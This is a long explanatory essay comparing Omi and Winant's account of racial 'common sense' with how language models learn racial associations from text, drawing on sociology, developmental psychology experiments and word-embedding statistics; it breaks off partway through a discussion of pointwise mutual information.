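# Racial common sense and language models: how far Omi and Winant's account explains what models absorb from text

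## What did Omi and Winant mean by race becoming "common sense"?

Racial formation theory is an account of how societies make, live by and change racial categories. The American sociologists Michael Omi and Howard Winant set it out in their 1986 book *Racial Formation in the United States*. In a short passage on learning, they wrote that people pick up the rules of racial classification "often without obvious teaching or conscious inculcation", and that race becomes "common sense". Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, also pick up racial categories and associations, from text that hardly anyone wrote to teach them.

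A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. Its developers first gather a corpus, the body of text it will learn from, which for a large model runs to trillions of words of web pages, books, forum posts and computer code. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the program works through the corpus and adjusts its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not been trained to act as an assistant. Developers do that in post-training, using sample answers, ratings of the model's answers and written principles. Omi and Winant's passage invites comparison mainly with pretraining, because post-training is deliberate teaching.

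### The Phipps case and the rule of descent

*Racial Formation*, the chapter that contains the passage (Omi and Winant 1994, chapter 4 of the book's second edition), opens on page 53 with Susie Guillory Phipps, who sued the Louisiana Bureau of Vital Records in 1982–83 to change her recorded race from black to white. She descended from an 18th-century white planter and a black slave. A 1970 state law counted as black anyone with at least 1/32 "Negro blood", equivalent to one black ancestor five generations back. The state's lawyer argued that Louisiana needed racial classification to satisfy federal record-keeping rules and to run programmes against genetic disease. Phipps's lawyer argued that racial entries on birth certificates were unconstitutional. He also challenged the 1/32 threshold, with the help of a retired Tulane University professor who cited research that most white Louisianans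 have at least one-twentieth "Negro" ancestry. One-twentieth is more than 1/32, so on those figures the law, applied consistently, would have classified most of the state's white population as black. Phipps lost, and the court upheld the state's right to classify and quantify racial identity.

Phipps considered herself white, but the state's records classified her as black. *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (Field, Blodgett and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes racial identity (how people identify themselves), observed race (what others take them to be) and reflected race (what they believe others take them to be). A legal classification based on ancestry, like the one applied to Phipps, may differ from all three.

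The Louisiana statute is a case of hypodescent, the rule that assigns a person of mixed ancestry to the lower-status group. The strictest form is the "one-drop rule", under which any African ancestor makes a person black. Heredity gives no reason to prefer this rule to its reverse, under which any European ancestor would make a person white. The federal census changed its categories several times before settling on the one-drop rule, as Benthall and Haynes (2019) describe in *Racial categories in machine learning*. The censuses of 1870 and 1880 had a category "mulatto", and that of 1890 added "quadroon" for people with one-quarter black ancestry. In 1900 only "Negro" remained. "Mulatto" returned in 1910 and 1920 and was dropped in 1930. Government agencies, markets and social custom enforced the one-drop rule, and in the account that Benthall and Haynes quote, people of mixed ancestry eventually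 internalised it.

Omi and Winant draw on the anthropologist Marvin Harris to contrast the American rule with Brazil's approach. Brazilians historically had no such rigid descent rule and recognised a range of intermediate categories, so full siblings could belong to quite different racial types. Louisiana law ruled that out. A family could therefore change race by moving from one country to the other. So nobody can learn the rule just by looking at people's faces, and a child who applies it must have learned it from the people around them.

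### Racial etiquette and the passage on learning

Most racial classification happens outside the courts. On page 59 of the second edition, Omi and Winant observe that race, along with sex, is among the first things people notice about a stranger, and that they use it for clues about who the stranger is. This habit becomes obvious when people meet someone they cannot place racially, which causes discomfort and, for a moment, "a crisis of racial meaning". Racial expectations about behaviour also become obvious when someone does not fit them. Omi and Winant's examples include police harassing a black banker who is walking in casual clothes in his own well-off neighbourhood, whites mistaking non-white people they meet for servants or tradespeople, and the belief that non-white colleagues owe their jobs to affirmative action.

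In the first edition, Omi and Winant use the term "racial etiquette" for the unwritten rules for reading race in daily interaction and acting accordingly. In their account, etiquette is more than obedience to the dominant group's rules, because it combines those rules with the values and beliefs of subordinated groups. Quotations of the passage often leave out this qualification.

Omi and Winant write that "everybody learns some combination, some version, of the rules of racial classification", along with their own racial identity. The result is "a way of comprehending, explaining, and acting in the world". Because people learn only "some version" of the rules, a black child in Chicago and a white child in rural Maine can learn different ones. Omi and Winant say this learning "often" happens without "obvious" teaching. They therefore allow that some people do get explicit lessons, from a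 parent, a segregated school or a statute like Louisiana's, and that other teaching goes on all the time without anyone recognising it as such.

The passage is ambiguous in a way that matters a great deal for the comparison with models. Omi and Winant speak of *rules of classification*, and hypodescent is a rule for deciding which category a person belongs to. But most of their everyday examples involve associations, which are learned links between a category and a trait, job, place or judgement. The police officer who stops the banker has no trouble classifying him, but wrongly assumes that black men do not live on that street. A person could absorb many associations and still have only a hazy grasp of the rules, or know the one-drop rule perfectly and reject every stereotype. Omi and Winant treat rules and associations as a single body of knowledge. That may be a fair description of people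 who grew up in the United States, but a model will not necessarily learn both.

### What the phrase takes from Gramsci

Omi and Winant take the term "common sense" from Antonio Gramsci, the Italian communist who wrote about it in the notebooks he kept in Mussolini's prisons between 1929 and 1935. For Gramsci, common sense is the stock of beliefs that people absorb from their surroundings without examining them, such as scraps of religion, outdated science, proverbs and the remains of old philosophies. He wrote that history has left "an infinity of traces" in each person but no inventory of them. These beliefs contradict one another, but hardly anyone notices because nobody put them together on purpose. This sense of the term has little to do with the "commonsense knowledge" of AI research, which covers facts such as that a dropped glass will probably break.

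Gramsci's larger political question was how a dominant group rules with so little open force. His answer was hegemony, the mixture of coercion and consent that, as Perlego's *What is Racial Formation Theory?* (2024) explains, works through education, politics and the media. Much of the consent rests on common sense, because people need little forcing to accept an arrangement that seems obvious. But Gramsci also thought that common sense kept changing, and that it held a core of sounder judgement, "good sense", which a political movement could develop into something coherent. The English phrase obscures the fact that common sense can feel like plain fact to those who hold it and still be something people can fight over.

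Race fits the description well. In *Towards a Phenomenology of Racial Embodiment* (1999), the philosopher Linda Martín Alcoff argues that early modern Europe combined the practice of classifying people by visible difference with a new liberal belief in universal humanity. This produced a contradictory account of race, and she writes that Western "common knowledge" in Gramsci's sense still suffers from it.

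Two US Supreme Court cases that Benthall and Haynes recount illustrate this more sharply. Naturalisation at the time was open to "free white persons" and, since 1870, to people of African descent. In 1922 the court refused citizenship to Takao Ozawa, a Japanese man, because he was "clearly of a race which is not Caucasian". Three months later it ruled that Bhagat Singh Thind, an Indian man whom the racial science of the day did count as Caucasian, was not white, because "white" meant what the common man understood by the word. The court had relied on racial science to exclude Ozawa, but turned to popular understanding when that science would not exclude Thind.

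Official categories have not become much more consistent since. Directive 15, the 1977 federal standard, set out five groups for government statistics. In the third edition of their book, quoted on Perlego, Omi and Winant point out that it defines only one group in explicitly racial terms. It defines another by culture, and another partly by affiliation or community recognition.

Common sense also includes the belief that race is natural. In *The Changing Meaning of Race*, Omi notes that biologists, geneticists and physical anthropologists long ago agreed that race is not a scientific concept rooted in discernible biological differences, while popular usage still defines it by skin colour, hair texture and other physical traits. The belief's persistence is easier to understand if people never held it as a theory, since a false theory ought to have faded when scientists withdrew their support.

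### Film and television

In the first edition, Omi and Winant argue that people learn racial common sense partly from the mass media. They write that film and television have shown audiences what members of racial minorities look like, how they behave and who they are. They hold that the media both reflect the dominant racial ideology and help to shape it.

Their main example is D. W. Griffith's *Birth of a Nation* (1915), a silent epic that treats the rise of the Ku Klux Klan after the Civil War with sympathy. White Americans' images of black people had varied a good deal by region, and the film helped to consolidate those images and, in Omi and Winant's word, "nationalize" them. Television scriptwriters have only seconds to establish a character, which a stereotype lets them do quickly, and a programme that must seem familiar to an enormous audience tends to use types the audience already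 knows.

The television example fits the passage on learning better than *Birth of a Nation* does. Griffith made an argument about Reconstruction, which the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People recognized when it campaigned against the film, so the teaching was fairly obvious. A scriptwriter who makes the maid black to save a line of dialogue does not intend to teach anything, but many such choices lead viewers to expect maids to be black. A corpus contains both propaganda and thoughtless shorthand, with no label to tell them apart. Griffith's film also raises a question about scale, because a medium that reaches everyone can merge many local versions of racial common sense into one, and a handful of models with more than a billion users might do the same.

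### Three editions

Omi and Winant have rewritten their definition of racial formation twice. In the 1986 edition (p. 61), they define it as a process in which social, economic and political forces settle "the content and importance of racial categories", while racial meanings shape those forces in turn. These forces are large and impersonal. In the preceding sentence, Omi and Winant already describe racial categories as forming, changing and disappearing.

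By 1994 Omi and Winant had built that idea into their definition of racial formation, which became the process by which racial categories are "created, inhabited, transformed and destroyed" (p. 55, quoted in Carbado and Harris, *New Racial Preferences*). The second edition also introduced the racial project, an effort that interprets race and ties that interpretation to the way institutions or resources are organised. A voting-rights campaign is a racial project, and so is a policy of stopping young black drivers. The concept linked large-scale forces to daily encounters, which the first edition had not clearly connected. Omi and Winant could now describe the actions of a senator and a shopkeeper as racial projects on different scales.

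The third edition, published in 2015, also replaces "categories" with "identities" and "inhabited" with "lived out". Racial formation is now the process by which "racial identities are created, lived out, transformed, and destroyed", a wording that Global Social Theory, a reference site, cites to page 109. The change matters for a comparison with machines, though sociologists may regard it as one of emphasis. A program trained on text could plausibly contain racial categories in some form, but it is hard to say what living out a racial identity would mean for a program. The analogy is therefore easier to defend under the second edition's definition than under the third's.

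The exact wording of the passage on learning comes from the earlier editions, so anyone quoting it should cite one of those. The publisher describes every chapter of the third edition (2015) as "radically revised and rewritten", but the premise behind the passage survived. On page 125, Omi and Winant still place racial projects at the level of "everyday experience and personal interaction", and still hold that both individuals and institutions carry them out, in dominant and subordinate groups alike.

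### Objections from other sociologists

The book's original opponents were social scientists who treated race as a by-product of ethnicity, class or nation, which they considered more basic. Omi and Winant (2008), in *Once More, with Feeling*, recall that the early reception left them "depressed, in fact", and that it was some years before other scholars seriously took up their approach. After that, Eduardo Bonilla-Silva and the sociologist Joe Feagin criticized Omi and Winant for attending to ideology at the expense of structure. Bonilla-Silva had already argued in *Rethinking Racism* (1997) that the field lacked a structural theory, and had proposed one built on "racialized social systems". According to the encyclopedia entry *Formation, Racial*, Feagin argues that the theory does little to help us understand how the wealth and assets white Americans accumulated have supported racial ideas.

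Feagin and Sean Elias pressed the point in 2013 in the journal *Ethnic and Racial Studies*. They argued that a theory in which racial meanings shift constantly and many groups contest them obscures the fact that white people built the American racial order, profited from it and still largely run it. Omi and Winant published their reply, *Resistance Is Futile?*, in the same issue. In their view, Feagin and Elias had described white domination as so complete that political action by people of colour and anti-racist whites could make no difference to it. They said this left the victories of the civil rights movement unexplained.

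Both sides have a point, and Omi and Winant move some way towards their critics in the third edition. They call white supremacy "an evolving hegemonic racial project", as quoted by Perlego, and on page 77 they describe slavery, conquest and the dispossession of indigenous peoples as the source of present racial divisions. But Feagin is still right that a definition of racial projects cannot by itself explain how one generation's advantage becomes the next generation's housing and schooling.

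The dispute also affects what we should expect a corpus to contain. If Feagin and Elias are right, the written record would lean heavily towards the outlook of the people who owned the presses, and a model trained on it would lean the same way. Omi and Winant's view suggests that the model would absorb a more mixed set of views, including those in abolitionist pamphlets and black newspapers. These are differences of degree, and measurement can settle some of them.

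Omi and Winant hold that everyday interaction reproduces race, but Kevin Whitehead, a sociologist who studies conversation, observes in *Categorizing the Categorizer* (2009) that they do not elaborate on how it does so and write largely about the state and social movements instead. The criticism was not hostile, since Winant had commented on an earlier draft. Whitehead's own study of talk in a race-training workshop describes one such mechanism. It also relies on a second notion of common sense, from the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who meant the shared grounds of inference that people use in daily life and assume others use in the same way. Gramsci emphasizes where common-sense beliefs came from and whom they serve, while Garfinkel emphasizes people's expectation that everyone else holds them too.

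Omi and Winant describe the conditions under which people learn about race and the result of that learning, but they say very little about how it happens. The situation is nearly reversed for language models, because engineers can write down the training procedure exactly but have to discover the resulting "common sense" by experiment. The comparison can therefore show only similarities in inputs and results, and it gives no reason to think that a child and a model learn in the same way.

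### From sociology to machine learning

Computer scientists have used other parts of Omi and Winant's book. Benthall and Haynes use the concept of the racial project to sort software into systems that ignore race, systems that are themselves racial projects, and systems that help their users carry out such projects. They focus on the racial labels in data. When journalists tested whether COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, was biased against black defendants, they took each defendant's race from the records of the Broward County Sheriff's Office in Florida, which had entered 343 cases as "Other". The long controversy that followed largely ignored how the office had decided each defendant's race. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) also draws on Omi and Winant to argue that racial categories belong to a particular time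 and project, and that fairness researchers should stop treating them as natural.

The closest work on language models starts from a related idea, strategic colourblindness, which is people's habit of not mentioning race even when it is plainly visible. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) had models from OpenAI and Anthropic decide how far to trust a stranger's report of the colour of a chip drawn from an urn, and varied only the description of the stranger. In the configuration with the widest gap, the model declined to assess a reporter described as Black in 46% of sessions and one described as white in 9%. The models gave race as a reason when the description used the English word "Black" but not when it used the Spanish *negro*. Arnold and colleagues attribute the behaviour to alignment, the training meant to keep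 a model from judging people by such traits, which is closer to deliberate instruction than to absorbing ideas from ordinary prose.

None of these works discusses the passage on learning, and nobody else appears to have applied it to language models. The comparison has to combine the sociology of race with the experimental study of models, two literatures that developed separately.

### The claims in the passage

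The passage is too compressed to test as a whole for that purpose. It and the surrounding pages make eight claims, and a model could fit some of them but not others.

1. **Everyone learns some version.** Nobody who grows up in a racially organised society escapes, though what people learn varies. The counterpart would be that any model trained on a broad corpus acquires some picture of race, and that different corpora produce different pictures.

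2. **People learn classification rules.** They can say, or at least act as if they knew, who counts as what. For a model this means more than linking "black" with certain jobs or neighbourhoods. It would have to handle a case like that of Phipps, and ideally know that Brazilians would handle it differently.

3. **People learn their own racial identity.** The rules apply to the learner, who has a place in the scheme and finds out what it is.

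4. **The teaching is seldom obvious.** Most of it happens through ordinary talk, images and conduct. This is the claim that makes pretraining look familiar, and the one that post-training complicates.

5. **The result guides explanation and action.** Racial common sense is something people use, to account for what a neighbour did or to decide whom to trust. A model that merely stored the associations, and never drew on them in its judgements, would not meet this condition.

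6. **It looks natural.** Those who hold it take a historical arrangement for a fact about bodies. Whether a program can take anything for granted is a harder question than whether its text presents race as self-evident.

7. **It mixes dominant rules with the values of subordinated groups.** Omi and Winant never describe racial common sense as a pure product of white opinion. In a corpus, the mixture depends on who wrote, whose writing survived and what the developers filtered out.

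8. **Political struggle changes it.** Omi and Winant call race a complex of meanings "constantly being transformed by political struggle", and one of their examples comes from Britain, where young people of Asian as well as Caribbean descent took up the word "black" as a name for themselves. They changed the category by using it, against the wishes of people with more power than they had.

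## How do people learn racial categories?

Developmental psychologists' experiments on how children come to sort people into kinds supply much of the mechanism that Omi and Winant left out. Young children learning about race rely heavily on what they hear, and many of them hold opinions about a racial group before they can reliably say who belongs to it. This fits badly with what most adults would probably guess, that children notice differences in skin colour and hair first and form opinions about the groups later.

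### Hearing about race and seeing it

*Children's understanding of racial groups*, by the American anthropologist and psychologist Lawrence Hirschfeld, describes an experiment with French three- and four-year-olds that Hirschfeld published in 1993. Half the children listened to a story that mentioned each character's race, occupation, build and gender, none of which mattered to the plot. The other half followed the same story in a cartoon picture book that showed the same traits. Hirschfeld then asked the children to retell the story. Both younger and older children who had heard it remembered the characters' race. Those who had seen the pictures almost never mentioned race, although they recalled a good deal about gender, occupation and mood.

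Some of the gap probably arises because a child who hears the word "black" only has to repeat it, while a child who sees a black character has to find the word. This is unlikely to explain all of it, since the picture-book children put plenty of other things they had seen into words. *Racial Categorization and Intergroup Relations in Children* distinguishes race awareness, the ability to recognise race from physical features, from racial categorisation, which is treating race as a meaningful way to group people. The picture-book children may have had race awareness without yet categorising people by race, so the result does not mean that they could not see skin colour.

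Hirschfeld was trying to explain why preschoolers showed racial bias in tests even though race had little to do with whom they chose as playmates and they often put people, including themselves, in the "wrong" racial category. In a common test, an adult describes someone who does something good, such as returning a lost wallet, or something bad or embarrassing, such as failing to spell his own name. The child then picks which of two people, one black and one white, fits the description. The psychologists John Williams and Kenneth Morland counted a child as clearly biased if at least 17 of 24 answers favoured the white figure, a score that a child answering at random would reach about 3% of the time. In their 1976 summary of several studies, 72% of the children reached it. Children's sorting of people by race became reliable only in elementary school, when race also began to affect their friendships.

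Hirschfeld proposes that the two kinds of behaviour draw on different information. Children build their ideas about racial groups from talk, and at first they have only a vague notion of which physical differences the words refer to. The attitude test removes that difficulty by showing two figures who differ in race and little else. In a playground, children differ in many ways, and a three-year-old does not know which of those differences the adults' words refer to.

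The test may also have contributed to the puzzle. Children had to choose 24 times, so aslight preference could add up to a high score, whereas on a playground other concerns, such as who has the ball, easily outweigh it. The 72% figure is also old, and more recent results are less uniform. *Children's Use of Race in Their Social Judgments* (2025), which compared children of several racial groups at several sites, reports that children overall favoured their own group in their attitudes, sharing of resources and desired closeness to others, but did not consistently give it higher status. White children showed these preferences fairly regularly, while the results for Black, Latine and Asian children varied by measure. Race also matters much less than gender at age three. In work that Shutts, Roben and Spelke (2013) review, three-year-olds strongly preferred items endorsed by children of their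 own gender but only weakly preferred those endorsed by children of their own race.

### The Lups and the Nifs

The children in all these studies had been hearing about race for years, so it is hard to tell how they first formed the categories. Baron, Dunham and colleagues (2014), in *Constraints on the Acquisition of Social Category Concepts*, avoided this problem by inventing two groups of cartoon figures, the Lups and the Nifs. In their story, two Lups always appeared together and behaved badly, stealing a pie and tearing up somebody's artwork, while the Nifs behaved neutrally or fairly well. The researchers then showed participants pairs of new characters, one from each group, and asked which had done a new good or bad thing and which they liked more. A child who blamed new Lups for new offences had formed a category, because the child had generalized from the two Lups in the story to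 others in the group.

The researchers asked the same questions before and after the story, and the answers beforehand were no better than chance. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often participants attributed new acts, similar to those in the story, to the group that had behaved that way in the story.

| What distinguished the groups | Behaviour in the story | Age 4 | Age 7 | Adults |
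|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group name only | Antisocial | +30 | +50 | not tested |
| Colour of skin or hat only | Antisocial | +3 (not significant) | +9 | +28 |
| Group name and colour | Antisocial | +12 | +42 | +38 |
| Group name and skin colour | Eating | +8 (not significant) | +2 (not significant) | −4 (not significant) |

In the first experiment, 35 four-year-olds and 30 seven-year-olds saw characters called Lups and Nifs, who could not be told apart by appearance. Both age groups expected new Lups to behave badly from the name alone. The seven-year-olds also attributed fewer good deeds to Lups and liked them less, which the four-year-olds did not reliably do.

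The second experiment, with 88 four-year-olds, 65 seven-year-olds and 53 adults, dropped the group names. Each character had a personal name, such as Dave or Sarah, and the groups differed in the colour of either their skin or their hats, which was red or purple. The four-year-olds did not form categories on any measure, but the seven-year-olds and adults did, though colour affected the seven-year-olds much less than group names had.

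In the third experiment, 69 four-year-olds, 63 seven-year-olds and 58 adults had both the name and the colour as cues. Now even the four-year-olds credited new Lups with fewer good deeds, by 19 points, although they still did not like them any less. Whether the colour was on the skin or the hat made no difference in the second or third experiment, even though children of these ages knew that people can change their hats but not their skin. These results count against several theorists' prediction that children would give special weight to features that look biological.

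The fourth experiment, with 31 four-year-olds, 41 seven-year-olds and 42 adults, kept the name and the skin colour but had the Lups spend the story eating. No age group expected new Lups to eat more than new Nifs, even though over 80% of participants remembered which group had been eating. The Lups ate as often as they had misbehaved in the earlier stories, so a learner who only tracked which things occur together should have linked them with eating. Baron and colleagues suggest that people already have some idea of what group membership can tell them, and don't expect it to predict eating because everyone eats. They also allow that the meals may have been harder to recognise as one kind of behaviour than the thefts and vandalism were.

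These experiments are good evidence that names matter more than looks when a young child first forms a social category. They do not show that a name is enough by itself, because the characters in the first three experiments also misbehaved together. The four-year-olds' results are also noisy. The effect was smaller with a name and a colour than with a name alone, which is hard to explain except by chance or distraction. Looks must matter later, as the researchers say, because a child who has learned from conversation that Lups exist still has to recognise one.

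### Four conditions that make race stand out

People differ in height, handedness and eye colour, and hardly any society divides its members by these. Bigler and Liben (2007), in *Developmental intergroup theory*, try to explain why children pick out some differences and ignore others. The American psychologists Rebecca Bigler and Lynn Liben name four factors that make a difference seem important to a child:

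- **Visibility.** Children can easily see the difference, as they can with skin colour and usually cannot with religion.
- **Relative size.** A group that makes up a small share of the people around a child attracts attention.
- **Explicit labelling and use.** Adults name the groups or organise activities by them. A teacher who greets the class with "Good morning, boys and girls" does this with gender.
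- **Implicit use.** Adults arrange life along group lines without mentioning it. In a segregated town, a child sees that people who look alike live on the same streets and attend the same churches.

Once a difference becomes important in this way, children sort people by it and begin to attach traits to the groups. Bigler and Liben conclude that prejudice may be largely under environmental control, since adults can change most of these conditions. Children in a society that paid no attention to race would still see skin colour, but on this theory they would consider it no more important than freckles.

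Children learn differently from explicit labelling than from implicit use. A speaker who labels two people tells the child directly that they belong to the same group, whereas in a segregated neighbourhood the child sees a pattern and has to come up with an explanation. Children who see that most people in the big houses are white could conclude that white people are cleverer, or that somebody kept the others out.

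Rizzo, Britton and Rhodes (2022), in *Developmental origins of anti-Black bias in White children in the United States*, studied White children aged four to eight. Among those with more exposure to racial inequality, children who attributed it to intrinsic differences between people were more likely to be biased against Black people, while those who recognised outside causes had more egalitarian attitudes. This was an association, and bias could also lead a child to prefer one explanation over the other. But it suggests that two children can grow up around the same inequality and learn opposite lessons from it.

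### When children learn the descent rule

In *Early developmental insights into the social construction of race*, Amemiya, Sodré and Heyman (2024) studied how children learn the rule for classifying people by race. They compared 123 children aged five to twelve in the United States, where race has more commonly been judged by ancestry, and in Brazil, where it has more commonly been judged by skin tone.

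At ages five to seven, the children in both countries thought that skin tone determined race. They would put a lighter and a darker child of the same parents in different racial categories, much as Marvin Harris had described Brazilian adults doing. By ages ten to twelve, the American children relied more on ancestry, while the Brazilian children relied on skin tone even more than the younger ones did. The two groups differed most over who counts as white. Among the older children, only the Brazilians still classified a light-skinned person with African ancestry as white.

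This study comes closer than any other described here to Omi and Winant's claim about rules. It suggests that American children start with something like the Brazilian rule and replace it with their own society's between about ages seven and ten. The sample was small once divided by country and age. The researchers also compared children of different ages instead of following the same children as they grew up, so they don't know what happened to the American children between those ages.

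### What the child brings

Hirschfeld thinks children learn about race so early because the mind is prepared for it. In his view, people have a specialised faculty, which he calls folk sociology, for detecting groups whose members seem to share a hidden, inherited nature. Psychologists call belief in such a nature essentialism, and people readily apply it to animals. Even young children think that a tiger with three legs and white fur is still a tiger because of something inside it.

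Earlier researchers had concluded that young children do not see race as permanent. When they asked what would happen if a white child were made up to look Inuit, five-year-olds said that the child's race had changed. Hirschfeld objects that the question was leading, because an adult who asks whether someone has changed seems to expect the answer yes. He asked instead about babies switched at birth. Four-year-olds expected a black couple's baby to grow up black even if a white couple raised it. Three- and four-year-olds thought much the same about build, expecting a heavy couple's baby to become heavy in a thin family. To compare the two traits, he asked whether a heavy black couple's child would be heavy and white or thin and black, and even three-year-olds chose the thin black child.

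Hirschfeld argues that the surrounding culture determines which groups the faculty settles on, so that a child in South Asia will treat caste as inborn and a child in North America will treat race that way. He does not claim that evolution built the idea of race itself into the mind. Young children seem to try out several candidates. American three-year-olds treated occupation as inborn as readily as they did race, but four-year-olds did not. In an unpublished study with the psychologist Susan Gelman, American four-year-olds were more likely to expect an adopted baby to share its new mother's physical traits if she had breast-fed it than if she had bottle-fed it. Europeans once believed something similar about wet nurses, though these children are unlikely to have heard of it. Five-year-olds no longer showed the difference.

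Gelman has since helped develop an account that gives language a larger role. Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie (2025), in *How generic language shapes the development of social thought*, argue that children learn which groups to essentialise largely from generics, statements about a whole category such as "girls like pink". In a typical experiment, children look through a picture book about an invented people called Zarpies. For the same picture, some hear "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs" and others hear "This Zarpie is scared of ladybugs". Those who hear the generic version become more likely to think that Zarpies are born that way and cannot be otherwise. The effect lasts at least several days, and researchers have found it in adults and in children aged four to nine.

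The content of the statement has surprisingly little effect on children's essentialism. In one study, children heard that Zarpies have striped hair because they are taught to paint stripes in it, a clear denial that the stripes come from an inner essence. They were still more essentialist than children who heard the same thing about a single Zarpie. In another study, one speaker said that Zarpies have striped hair and a second replied, "No they don't!" The exchange didn't settle whether Zarpies have striped hair, but both speakers had talked as if Zarpies were a kind, and the children became more essentialist. Their essentialism rose less when the second speaker answered that only *this* Zarpie had striped hair.

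Something similar may happen with race at home. In research that Rhodes and colleagues cite, American parents who used a higher proportion of generics when talking about race had children with more racial bias, even though most of the statements were about injustice, such as "Black people face discrimination". How often the parents mentioned race was unrelated to their children's bias. These findings are correlations, but an experiment supports one step in this process. Parents whom researchers had led to think of an invented group in essentialist terms then used more generics about it when they talked to their children. Adults can therefore pass on a belief they never state and may not know they hold. Most of this research comes from majority-race, relatively well-off American families, so it may not describe how children elsewhere learn.

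The two accounts are closer than they first appear. Hirschfeld needs a culture to tell the child which groups count. Rhodes and colleagues accept that children expect some social categories to mark deep differences and look for them, since otherwise children would treat a generic statement about a social group like one about hair or ladybugs. The accounts still differ on how specialised that expectation is and whether it has its own evolutionary history. Kinzler and Spelke (2011) describe two possible sources of infants' early preferences, a general liking for whatever is familiar or an evolved sensitivity to particular social categories. Gender, age and kinship are good candidates for an evolved sensitivity, because people in every human community have always differed in them. Race is a poor candidate, since few people met anyone from another continent before long-distance travel.

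Other evidence suggests Hirschfeld overestimated how much children believe about race. In *The Nature and Consequences of Essentialist Beliefs About Race in Early Childhood*, Mandalaywala, Ranger-Murdock and colleagues (2019) tested 203 children who were about five and a half on average. The children thought skin colour was inherited and stable, but they rejected the stronger idea that an inherited racial essence determines how people behave or what they are like. They expected a child's character to depend on where the child grew up.

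Hirschfeld's switched-at-birth questions were about bodies, so the answers he got are compatible with these. They are also compatible with the findings from Brazil and the United States. A child who believes that colour is inherited and that colour determines race will say that a black couple's baby grows up black, and will also put a light and a dark sibling in different categories. The child can give both answers without believing in a racial essence or a rule of descent.

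Some of the children, who were Black and White New Yorkers, did hold the stronger belief, that race determines behaviour. According to the Society for Research in Child Development's *Young Children View People's Behavior, Psychological Characteristics As Shaped by Their Environments* (2018), children in racially homogeneous neighbourhoods were more likely to hold it than those in mixed ones. Bigler and Liben's idea of implicit use would predict this difference, though families in the two kinds of neighbourhood probably differ in other ways too. Mandalaywala and Rhodes, in *Racial Essentialism is Associated with Prejudice Towards Blacks*, link the belief to prejudice among White children of the same age.

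### How much of this is "without obvious teaching"?

Omi and Winant were largely right that people learn about race without explicit lessons. *Young Children & Implicit Racial Biases*, an essay published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, points out that American adults seldom teach racial bias step by step, as they teach reading, and seldom reward it. Many openly discourage it, but children acquire it anyway. Adults also tend to start talking about race late. *They're not too young to talk about race*, from the American advocacy group EmbraceRace, cites research in which the average adult thought these conversations should begin at around age five. By that age, most of the children in Williams and Morland's summary had already shown a clear bias.

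Children might learn racial categories without obvious teaching because adults teach them without realising it, or because children supply much of the content themselves. Omi and Winant had the first explanation in mind, and the research on generics gives them better support than they had in 1986. A mother who tells her son that Black people face discrimination means to teach him about injustice, but she may also be unknowingly teaching him that Black people are a natural kind. If Hirschfeld is right, the second explanation matters too, and children would find essences in social groups with very little help. The children who rejected racial essences at five make the strong form of that claim harder to believe.

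Teaching still includes more than Omi and Winant's phrase suggests. A child cannot work out from skin colour alone that English speakers call a certain group of people "black", so somebody has to use the word in the child's hearing. The four-year-olds who met the Lups could not form the category without its name. Adults openly use such names around children all the time, though few would call it teaching.

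The descent rule is the hardest part of racial learning to classify as taught or untaught. American children seem to adopt it in the middle years of elementary school, when they may be learning about slavery and segregation in class, asking relatives about the family, or hearing how people describe someone with one black parent. Amemiya and colleagues show that children learn the rule, but not from whom. The evidence for learning without obvious teaching is therefore good for associations and for the belief that races are natural kinds, but weakest for the rules of classification, which are the subject of Omi and Winant's sentence.

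## How does a language model pick up associations with racial groups from text?

A language model learns racial associations the same way it learns that "salt" goes with "pepper", by learning which words tend to occur together and which occur in similar contexts. Engineers know this procedure exactly, so they can trace an association step by step from the corpus into the model.

### Words that keep similar company

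In the 1950s the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth proposed that words which appear in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, which linguists call the distributional hypothesis. For example, someone who has never seen the word "tarn" can guess that it means a small lake after reading that hikers swam in one, that it froze in January and that a stream ran out of it.

A computer can use the same clues by giving every word an embedding, a list of numbers (or vector) similar to map coordinates. The program adjusts the numbers until words that people use in similar ways are close together. Researchers usually measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two words' vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

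Word embeddings can place words close together even when their meanings differ. Arseniev-Koehler and Foster (2020), in *Machine learning as a model for cultural learning*, trained word2vec, an embedding program from 2013, on *New York Times* articles about diet, fitness and body weight. The closest word to "obese" was "overweight", with a cosine similarity of 0.80, but "underweight" came next at 0.65, because writers use all three words in similar sentences. "Black" and "white", as words for people, should be close for the same reason. Racial associations therefore have to show in the smaller differences between the words that appear around each.

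### Co-occurrence and chance

Simply counting how often two words occur near each other is not enough, because common words occur near everything. "The" appears beside "Jamal" far more often than any insult does, and this reveals nothing about how people write about men called Jamal. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this by comparing the observed count with the count that chance would produce:

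PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

Here P(x) is the proportion of text windows (stretches of, say, ten words) that contain the word x, and P(x, y) is the proportion that contain both x and y.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a corpus has a million windows. "Jamal" occurs in 1,000 of them and "thug" in 2,000. If the two words occurred independently, they would share about 2 windows, since 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.002 = 2. They share 8, four times as many, so their PMI is log₂(4) = 2. "Greg" also occurs in 1,000 windows but shares only 2 with "thug", the number expected by chance, so the ratio is 1 and the PMI is log₂(1) = 0.

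Eight windows in a million are easy to miss, and the eight writers may not have meant to generalize about men called Jamal. One may have been naming the villain of a novel, while another was complaining that the police treat every Jamal as a thug. Both uses raise the count equally, because PMI doesn't depend on what a sentence asserts. Something similar happened to the children who became more essentialist about Zarpies after hearing one speaker contradict another.

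PMI is also unreliable for rare words. If two words are expected to share 0.01 windows by chance but share one, their PMI is 6.6, based on a single sentence. This problem affects uncommon names and groups that few people write about.

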